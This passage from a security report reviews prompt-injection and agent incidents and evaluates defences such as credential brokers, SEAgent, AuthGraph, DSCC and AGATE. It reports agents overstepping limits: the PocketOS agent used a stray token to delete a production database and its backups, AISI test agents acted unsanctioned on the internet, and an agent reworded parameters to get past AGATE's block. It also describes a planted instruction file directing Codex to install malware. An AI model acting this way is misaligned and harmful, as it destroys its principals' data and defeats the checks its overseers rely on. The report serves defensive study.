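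The clearest case of text planted on a victim's machine is an instruction file that the company Forever Security found in a Downloads folder. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026), a news digest by the anoni.net community, describes the file, and the digest's Chinese edition, *AI 程式開發工具的擴充套件後門與惡意指引檔* (2026), gives more detail. The file looked like a set of engineering guidelines but contained instructions for Codex to change its settings for the whole machine, connect to an MCP server chosen by the attacker and install a malicious package. The attempt failed because Forever Security's product blocked the package before it was installed.

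Codex follows such files only in trusted folders, but a Downloads folder becomes trusted once the user has worked there. A website can place a file in that folder without the user clicking anything. The researchers did not know how this file had arrived.

The same digest covers an attack that did not involve prompt injection, although people could easily think it did. On October 29, 2026, a tampered version of the Claude Code extension was available for about 11 hours in the marketplace of the code editor Cursor. Hall (2026), in *Official Claude Code Extension Compromise*, found that the extension tried to set up lasting remote access to the machine. It did this with ordinary code that ran when the extension loaded, without involving the agent. Cursor estimated that at most 5,000 users were affected. The remote login needed administrator rights and would have failed on most machines, but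 the attacker's key remained on the machine even where the login failed.

### PocketOS: a deleted database and no attacker

PocketOS makes booking software for car-rental firms. On April 24, 2026, its coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database. The founder described the event in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (Crane).

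The agent was doing a routine task in the *staging* environment, a copy of the system used for testing, when it encountered a credential mismatch. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume. It searched for a token, found one in an unrelated file, and used it to call the API of Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider. The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups attached to the volume. The newest copy that PocketOS could restore was three months old. The next morning, rental firms had no booking records for the customers at their counters.

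Someone at PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains. Abdelwahab, giving Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writes that the token covered the whole account and the request was authenticated, so Railway's system carried it out as it would have for any deployment script. Railway later recovered the data, apparently in full according to Tom's Hardware. It also changed its API so that volumes deleted that way can be recovered for 48 hours, as those deleted through the dashboard already could (Railway, 2026).

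Crane says that every Railway token has full permissions. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, limited to a workspace, a project or an environment, but admits that the page for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious. Both can be right, because the narrower tokens limit which resources a holder can reach, while Crane also wanted to limit operations, so that a token for domains could not delete data. Parkinson and colleagues' operation-resource pairs cover both kinds of excess permission.

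Crane emphasizes the agent's written "confession", in which it listed the rules it had broken. The confession is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because the model wrote it afterwards in response to an accusing question. It does confirm that the rules were in the agent's instructions and did not prevent the deletion.

The agent found a secret in a local file and used it to gain a cloud identity, as a hijacked release assistant would, but without any outside text prompting it. This counts against Ji and colleagues' assumption that agents escalate only when outside input prompts them to. It looks more like the behaviour that Yang and colleagues measured, in which a fault leads an agent to use a more powerful tool. Even a perfect defence against injection would not have protected the database, but a token limited to web domains would have, whether the agent had misjudged its task or an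 attacker had misled it.

### What caused each incident

| Incident | Result | Hops that occurred | Part played by an injected instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q | Failed attempt | None on users' machines | None; the code that carried the prompt did not run |
| Nx packages | Confirmed harm | Command to secret; secret to GitHub accounts | None; malware prompted local AI tools directly |
| UNC6426 | Confirmed harm | Command to secret to cloud identity to a new administrator role | None |
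| Cline package | Confirmed compromise, limited harm | Text to command to secret to publishing identity | Very probably the cause |
| Worms using hooks | Confirmed compromises | Command to secret; persistence in configuration | None needed |
| Instruction file for Codex | Blocked attempt | None confirmed | It was the whole attack |
| Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace | Confirmed compromise, extent unclear | Command to attempted persistence | None |
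| PocketOS | Accident, data recovered | Command to secret to cloud identity | None; no attacker |

The first hop and the later ones have therefore all happened to real organisations, but in no case in the table did an injected instruction lead to access to a cloud account. The closest case is Cline, where the stolen secret gave access to a package registry. AgentCorruption demonstrated an attack that went from an injected instruction to a cloud account.

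A list of known incidents isn't enough to calculate how often injection attempts succeed. That requires counting both the agents that read planted text and those that acted on it, but failed attempts rarely become public. Forever Security learned of the file for Codex because its own product stopped the installation. In the Cline case, the intruder closed the issue about five minutes after opening it and changed its title to "user error". Without the public archive, connecting the stolen token to an injection would have been much harder.

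Victims may not know about an attack or its cause. Wiz told more than 50 large organisations that the Nx attack had affected them, and the vast majority had not heard of it before. By November 2, neither Cursor nor Anthropic had explained how the tampered extension appeared under Anthropic's verified account.

Logs are of limited help in identifying prompt injection because they record which identity made a call, but not why. Railway's system treated the agent's deletion like any other authenticated request. AWS issued credentials to UNC6426 through a trust relationship that the victim company had set up on purpose. If an injected agent had made the same requests, the cloud logs might have looked similar, and investigators without the agent's transcript could easily have recorded the case as a stolen credential. Public incident counts probably understate injection for this reason.

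Another, simpler explanation for the small number of confirmed cases is that attackers have easier methods. The Nx malware got most of its secrets without AI, and the worms switched to hooks, which work even if the model doesn't follow the attacker's instructions. According to Infosecurity Magazine's summary of Google Cloud's findings for the second half of 2025, attackers favoured software vulnerabilities over stolen credentials as a way into cloud environments. Even the Cline intruder used command injection one day and prompt injection the next. An attacker this willing to switch methods will target the agent when it is the weakest point, as it was at Cline, where text from a stranger led directly to shell access.

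## Tests of the defences that limit how far an attack spreads

A company that can't be sure its agent will ignore planted instructions can still try to stop an attack from spreading. Some defences keep credentials away from the agent or limit what the credentials can do, and these work whatever the model does. Others check tool calls before they run. Researchers have tested the tool checks more thoroughly, mostly in simulated workplaces, but none of the tests below covers a full cascade.

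### Isolation and credential brokers

A sandbox can stop an attacker who can run commands from reaching secrets. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a guide from the US government agencies NIST, NSA and CISA for organisations that train or test very capable agents, recommends single-use machines where possible and a monitored gateway that allows traffic only to listed addresses. A single-use machine would have protected the engineer's key, because a settings file from an old repair would no longer have been on the disk. But the operator has to know in advance what a task needs. For example, a build that downloads a component from an unlisted address will fail.

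A sandbox offers no protection against actions it permits. *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) describes a cybersecurity challenge that the UK's AI Security Institute ran 122 times with several models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, including an attempt to contribute malicious code to a public project. The sandbox allowed more than the institute intended, so the agents didn't have to escape it.

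A *credential broker* is a separate program that holds the secrets and makes authenticated requests for the agent. In *Caging the Agents* (2026), the broker runs in a neighbouring container. The agent sends it a request without a key, and the broker adds the key, forwards the request and returns the answer. An attacker who takes over the agent can send requests through the broker but can't copy the keys. The broker also limits how often the agent can make requests, which destinations it can reach and how much it can send.

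*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* describes Corvic AI's September 2026 test of its own broker. The researchers ran 16 checks from inside the sandbox where the agent's code runs, and all 16 gave the secure result. A request to GitHub succeeded although the code that sent it held no key. The researchers found no credentials in the sandbox's 20 environment variables or in 12 common file locations, and they could not reach the AWS or Google metadata service. One connection failed, without leaking the key, because the broker put the key in a different part of the request from where the service expected it.

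These checks are good evidence that the broker kept keys out of that sandbox, but they don't measure how well it resists an attacker who adapts. The researchers also did not test redirects, in which a permitted address forwards a request elsewhere. They rated eight threats before and after adding the broker, on a scale up to 25. The rating for finding a credential in the sandbox fell from 20 to 4, but the rating for a connection with too many permissions fell only from 20 to 15. These ratings are judgments, but the smaller drop makes sense because an attacker can still use a key that allows deletion to delete data when the broker holds it.

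Two other designs are meant to narrow what the agent can ask for. In *CapSeal*, Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026) propose a broker that grants specific actions instead of general use of a key. They built a prototype and set out a plan for testing it against injection. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes keeping keys in hardware and requiring a person to sign a statement of what the agent may do.

OWASP advises developers to handle privileged functions in ordinary code instead of giving tokens to the model. Its list of MCP risks includes long-lived tokens and secrets kept in model memory or logs. But many agent frameworks still guide developers to store keys as unencrypted environment variables, according to *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026).

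### Version 2 of the metadata service

With version 1 of the AWS metadata service, a program gets the role's credentials by sending an ordinary read request to a fixed address. This is the same type of request a browser sends to load a page, so an outsider who can make a faulty web application fetch an address can get the credentials too. Version 2 adds steps that such an application usually can't perform:

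1. The caller sends a PUT request, a type that programs normally use to store data, and asks for a session of up to six hours.
2. The service returns a secret token, which works only on that machine.
3. The caller includes the token in a header, a labelled field attached to the request, each time it asks for credentials.

AWS's Instance Metadata Service Version 2 requires a PUT request to obtain a session token, so a tool that can only load pages fails at the first step. AWS's *How Instance Metadata Service Version 2 works* explains that the service also rejects session requests containing a header that proxies often add to record the original caller's address, which guards against misconfigured proxies. To protect machines misconfigured as routers or network firewalls, the service sends the token in a packet that, by default, expires as soon as a machine tries to forward it. AWS reports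 that requiring a PUT request and then the token protects against the "vast majority" of the real-world request-forging flaws it analysed, but gives no figures.

None of these steps identifies which program is calling, so a command in an agent's shell can complete them all. A web-request tool can do the same if it lets the agent choose the request type and headers. To stop shell commands from doing this, the operator has to use a firewall rule to block the agent's local user from reaching the address, or switch the service off if nothing on the machine needs it.

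The main drawback of version 2 is the work of updating old software. AWS left both versions on at launch, so an attacker could still use version 1. InfoQ (2023) reported that AWS would change the default from mid-2024, and quoted an AWS vice president as saying that customers get the full benefit only after disabling version 1. AWS also marks credentials with the version that issued them, so customers can write policies that reject credentials from version 1.

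### Short-lived credentials and narrower roles

In May 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance on agents (CISA, 2026). According to CyberScoop, it recommends a verified identity for each agent and short-lived credentials. In September 2026, NIST completed guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse (NIST, 2026).

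A short credential lifetime helps most when an attacker finds a credential long after it was stored, as with the engineer's key. It helps less during an attack, because the Zealot agents copied a dataset within minutes and UNC6426 could request new credentials through the victim's own pipeline.

Limiting the role reduces what the attacker can do in that time. The best evidence is AWS's change to its default AgentCore role, which blocked access to other agents' conversations and stored keys without requiring customers to remove any tools. If each agent has its own role, limited to that agent's resources, a company can add agents without increasing what an attacker can reach by compromising the first one.

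Someone has to work out which permissions each role needs, and a role that is too narrow makes legitimate tasks fail. The AWS case includes no figures for the setup work or the failed tasks. Even with a narrow role, an attacker can still use every permission the task needs, including the release assistant's permission to upload packages.

### Mandatory access control

The defences that check tool calls try to interrupt the attack earlier. Ji and colleagues' system, SEAgent, uses *mandatory access control*, in which the operator sets rules that the programs subject to them cannot change. SEAgent applies these rules to the flow of information between tools.

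In SEAgent, the operator first labels each tool by whether it deals with local, external or physical things, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive the operation is, and whether its output is trustworthy or private. SEAgent then builds a graph of each task as it runs. If a text message tells a messaging agent to have the settings agent uninstall a program, the graph shows a path from the user through both agents to the uninstall tool. SEAgent checks the path against its rules before the tool runs. One rule blocks any path from unfiltered outside content to a tool that performs write or execute operations of moderate or high sensitivity.

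On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel, Slack and office tasks, attacks succeeded 39.14% of the time without protection and never with SEAgent. Attacks also never succeeded with SEAgent on InjecAgent, where 7% to 80% had succeeded without protection, depending on the kind of attack. Checking SEAgent's rules took less than six milliseconds on average.

The rule works so well because it doesn't have to recognize an attack. For the same reason, it could block a user's own request to pay an invoice that arrived by email. Ji and colleagues measured false denials on a different benchmark, API-Bank, and found none in tasks with one or two tools and a rate of 5.13% in tasks with three or more. Only two tasks were wrongly denied, and both used a Wikipedia tool labelled as unfiltered. They didn't report how many legitimate AgentDojo tasks the agent finished under SEAgent, so the results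 don't show both a zero attack success rate and a low false-denial rate on the same tasks.

SEAgent clears the agent's context after each round and restores only the relevant entries from a separate memory, along with a record of where each came from. A sentence planted in a web page therefore stays linked to that page in later requests. With this memory on, the share of correct tool calls in API-Bank fell from 73% to 68% overall, and from 74% to 50% in two-tool tasks. The only evidence for the defence against hostile agents is a single case study.

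SEAgent allows any action that no rule forbids, so a missing rule or a wrong label can let a harmful action through. Some rules can also prompt the user for approval, and the user may choose to allow a pattern permanently. Permanent approval creates the same risk as the "Always Allow" option for the file-search tool described earlier.

### Policies for a whole chain of tools

The Dynamic Security Control Compositor (DSCC), designed by Schneider and colleagues at Microsoft, can reject a combination of tools before the session starts. Each tool has a policy stating how sensitive its data may be (public, internal, confidential or restricted), whether the data may leave the organisation and which network zones the tool may run in. DSCC combines the policies of all the tools in a session by taking the strictest value for each setting, so adding a tool can tighten the combined policy but never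 relax it.

DSCC has to check the whole set of tools together, not just pairs, because any two of three tools may share a permitted network zone even though no single zone is permitted for all three. During the session, DSCC also tracks the most sensitive data the agent has read. If an agent queries confidential salary data and then tries to upload a file to an outside service, DSCC blocks the upload and ends the session.

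Schneider and colleagues computed the results for 32 tools governed by 16 policies. In the default *clearance mode*, which allows only tools with the same sensitivity level to work together, DSCC blocked 79.2% of policy pairs and 95.5% of triples. In *taint mode*, which allows tools at different levels to work together as long as sensitive data cannot reach an outbound tool, it blocked 42.5% of pairs and 60.5% of triples.

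These percentages describe the catalogue and don't measure protection. Schneider and colleagues ran no attacks and demonstrated the runtime checks on only three worked scenarios. They also had no set of ordinary tasks for measuring false denials, but the catalogue suggests that clearance mode would often block such tasks. It classes the shell as restricted and the file reader as confidential, so a coding agent could not use both in one session. Nor could an agent use the email tool alongside any tool under a different policy.

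Taint mode is more practical, but its labels mainly protect secrecy. It would let an agent read an internal wiki and use a shell in the same session, so an instruction planted in the wiki could still make the agent delete files.

### Comparing actions with the task

*Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) presents AuthGraph, a system designed to separate legitimate uses of outside content from hostile ones. It builds one graph of what the task authorizes and another of what the agent does.

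A planning model produces the first graph from only the user's request and the list of tools, so a planted instruction cannot influence it. The graph lists the expected calls and, for each important parameter, which tool may supply the value. Suppose a user asks an agent to book a flight and a hotel, and a hotel listing contains a fake flight code and an instruction to use it. The graph includes the booking call, but the flight code may come only from the flight search. AuthGraph doesn't find the code in the flight search's results, so it blocks the booking.

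Wang and colleagues tested AuthGraph on AgentDojo, which has 97 tasks and 629 injection scenarios, and on AgentDyn, which has more open-ended tasks. With GPT-4o, AuthGraph lowered the attack success rate from 40% to 1% on AgentDojo and from 39% to 2% on AgentDyn. Task completion without an attack fell from 79% to 76% on AgentDojo and from 53% to 51% on AgentDyn. With the smaller GPT-4o-mini, completion on AgentDyn fell more, from 50% to 37%. Wang and colleagues did not count false denials separately, so these completion rates serve as a proxy for them. AgentDojo tasks also took almost twice as long with AuthGraph and used about four times as much text.

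When the researchers removed the check on where parameters come from, attack success on AgentDojo rose from 1% to 18%. A list of permitted tools would therefore have missed many of these attacks.

AuthGraph can't detect a false value if it comes from the expected source. Ji and colleagues exploited this kind of weakness in CaMeL, another system that plans from the user's request alone. In the attack, a homeowner asked an agent to let in their daughter, whose ID was in a recent message. An attacker had added a different ID to the message, and the agent gave access to the person with that ID. AuthGraph would probably allow this too, because the ID came from the right message. SEAgent could block it if the operator had labelled messages as unfiltered, but then it would also block the daughter.

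AuthGraph's planner also has to revise the plan when a task, such as replying to urgent emails, depends on what the agent finds. The planner can add only tools from a preset list, but an attacker may still be able to misuse those tools.

### Checking authority and the source of data

*AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses fixed rules instead of a model to make the final decision. It checks who authorized an action and where its data came from.

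In AGATE, authority can come from the operator's settings or from a real approval in the harness, but not from a sentence in a document that says the user has already agreed. Each approval covers one tool with exactly the parameters the person saw, so the agent needs a new approval if it changes the recipient of a payment. By default, an approval expires after 30 minutes or three uses. If the operator has permitted a tool in general, AGATE doesn't ask for approval of each ordinary call.

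AGATE traces data by recording short fragments of what the agent reads and looking for them in later tool calls. If text from a private file appears in a request to an outside address, AGATE can block the request even though the agent is permitted to use both the tool that read the file and the tool that sends the request.

The study's 153 attack records describe how agents behaved in attack scenarios, where many refused, but don't compare attack success with and without AGATE on the same tasks. The nearest comparison covers 12 business scenarios. The agent called the targeted tool in all 12 on OpenCode, where AGATE could only record calls, and in 2 on DeepSeek Harness, where AGATE could block them. One of the two calls on DeepSeek Harness was a legitimate message to the right person. The harnesses differed in other ways, so AGATE may not account for the whole gap.

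The other was a bypass, in which a planted memory file contained a claim that the user had permanently approved deleting emails. AGATE blocked the agent's first attempt because the parameters matched text from a recorded source. The agent then rewrote the parameters and reached the deletion tool, which only simulated a deletion in this test. Matching copied text is a fragile defence because language models are good at rewording.

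AGATE also interrupted harmless work. It denied steps in 6 of 11 file-processing scenarios, with eight denials in total. Five came from legitimate reuse of text, two from false matches on file names, and one from a correctly applied rule. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how many tasks failed as a result.

The table compares the four tool-level defences. The attack rates come from different versions of the tests, so they do not establish a ranking.

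| Defence | Test set | Attack success, without and with the defence | Cost to useful work |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEAgent | AgentDojo | 39.14%; 0% | False denials in 0% to 5.13% of API-Bank tasks, depending on the number of tools |
| AuthGraph with GPT-4o | AgentDojo | 40%; 1% | Task completion fell from 79% to 76% |
| AuthGraph with GPT-4o | AgentDyn | 39%; 2% | Task completion fell from 53% to 51% |
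| DSCC | Combinations of 16 policies | Not measured | 79.2% of pairs blocked in clearance mode, 42.5% in taint mode; false denials not measured |
| AGATE | 153 attack records and 11 harmless scenarios | Not measured | Denials in 6 of the 11 harmless scenarios |

### The release assistant with these defences

Suppose the company gives the release assistant a sandbox, a broker and a narrower role, and also tries the tool-level checks, while the attacker still controls one library's website.

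The tool-level checks apply to the first hop, from the page to a command. SEAgent would block the attacker's command because the shell call follows unfiltered web content. It would also block the company's own test commands if they ran after the assistant read the release notes. With the labels in its test catalogue, DSCC would not allow the web reader and the file reader in the same session, so the company would have to split the job. AuthGraph could allow the usual build commands and block one copied from the page. But release notes often explain how to install a new version, and if the plan accepts commands from them, the attacker's command would pass.

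If it does pass, the second hop fails. The sandbox exposes only the source code and build tools to the command, and it blocks the metadata service. The engineer's key is outside the sandbox and the broker holds the upload credentials, so the attacker has no secret to use in the cloud. Asking the broker to start a new program there would also fail, because the narrower role no longer includes that permission.

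Two risks remain. The attacker's website has to be on the list of permitted addresses, so a hijacked assistant could send source code to that site by hiding it in the address of a page request. The company can prevent this by letting the web reader open only addresses that a person has listed in full. The command could also alter the package before the assistant uploads it. The upload is an authorized part of the task, and the person approving it would see the expected file going to the expected folder. Comparing the package with one built without the assistant could reveal the change.

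### Model resistance, human approval or hard limits

Security specialists disagree about which protection to rely on most. Model resistance acts at the first hop and needs no list of permissions. The low rates of successful injection for recent Claude models show how much training can improve it. A resistant agent can also still complete its tasks. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, an agent using SecAlign, a method that retrains a model to favour legitimate instructions, completed 76% of tasks on AgentDojo, while 2% of attacks succeeded. On AgentDyn, 9% of attacks succeeded.

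However, a model's judgment depends on how the attacker presents the request. In Zhang and colleagues' runs without AGATE, agents refused 52% of the time when the attack was visible in the text, but only 17% when the text looked like routine work. The two sets used different tasks, so wording may not explain the whole difference. Ji and colleagues also added an attacker's instruction to the owner's request and got an agent protected by SecAlign to open a front door.

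The best argument for human approval is that a person may know things that aren't in any policy, such as whether the company meant to delete a database today. The agencies' joint guidance calls for a person to approve high-impact actions, and for system designers, not the agent, to choose which actions those are. AGATE's exact approvals strengthen this safeguard because an attacker can't use consent for one payment to make another. But people who see too many prompts stop reading them, and many experienced users of coding agents approve everything automatically.

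Hard permission limits work even when the model and the person both make a mistake. They also protect against accidents, such as the deletion of PocketOS's database. Schneider and colleagues add that wrongly blocking a task is less harmful than wrongly allowing one, because a company can notice the blocked task and correct the policy but may be unable to undo a leak.

That argument is weaker when a control often blocks legitimate actions, because users will press for exceptions or switch it off. CaMeL stopped every attack in Wang and colleagues' tests, but the agent completed none of the AgentDyn tasks.

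Much of the disagreement is about how much useful work a limit prevents, which differs between hops. Limits on credentials should hinder the release assistant little, since it never needs the engineer's key or the right to start programs. Limits on information flow hinder it more, because its job requires it to act on outside text. The case for hard limits is therefore strongest for secrets and cloud roles. Approval suits the few actions that are rare and hard to reverse. The model's own resistance to injection matters most where outside text has to influence the work and no simple rule can separate good influence from bad.

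### Recovery after an attack

Because revoking a stolen key leaves new identities and altered memory in place, a company should clean up in this order:

1. Stop the agent and any program or pipeline the attacker may have changed, and save the logs and transcripts.
2. Revoke the stolen keys and end any temporary sessions the attacker obtained with them.
3. Delete the users, roles and keys the attacker created.
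4. Restore code, settings and agent memory from copies older than the attack.
5. Issue new credentials with narrower permissions, and test the limits before restarting the agent.

NIST, NSA and CISA recommend keeping clean copies for recovery, rehearsing the response and checking that the incident is contained before an agent resumes work. The agent's identity should not have permission to delete those copies, as it did at PocketOS. The agencies' guide defines a "control incident" narrowly, excluding actions caused mainly by prompt injection because an adversary instructed them. A company that adopts this definition will need a separate category for injection, or its records will omit these attacks.

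The fourth step depends on knowing when the attacker first changed something. AGATE can help because it saves proposed changes to protected memory files as drafts until the operator approves them. This covers the agent's ordinary writing and editing tools, but a shell command could change the same file without creating a draft. AGATE's activity log is also incomplete. In scenarios with a known sequence of events, it captured 87% to 89% of the expected stages, and in an earlier deployment it missed an effect about 25 seconds after a tool finished. Investigators should therefore compare the agent's log with the cloud provider's records and inspect the memory itself.
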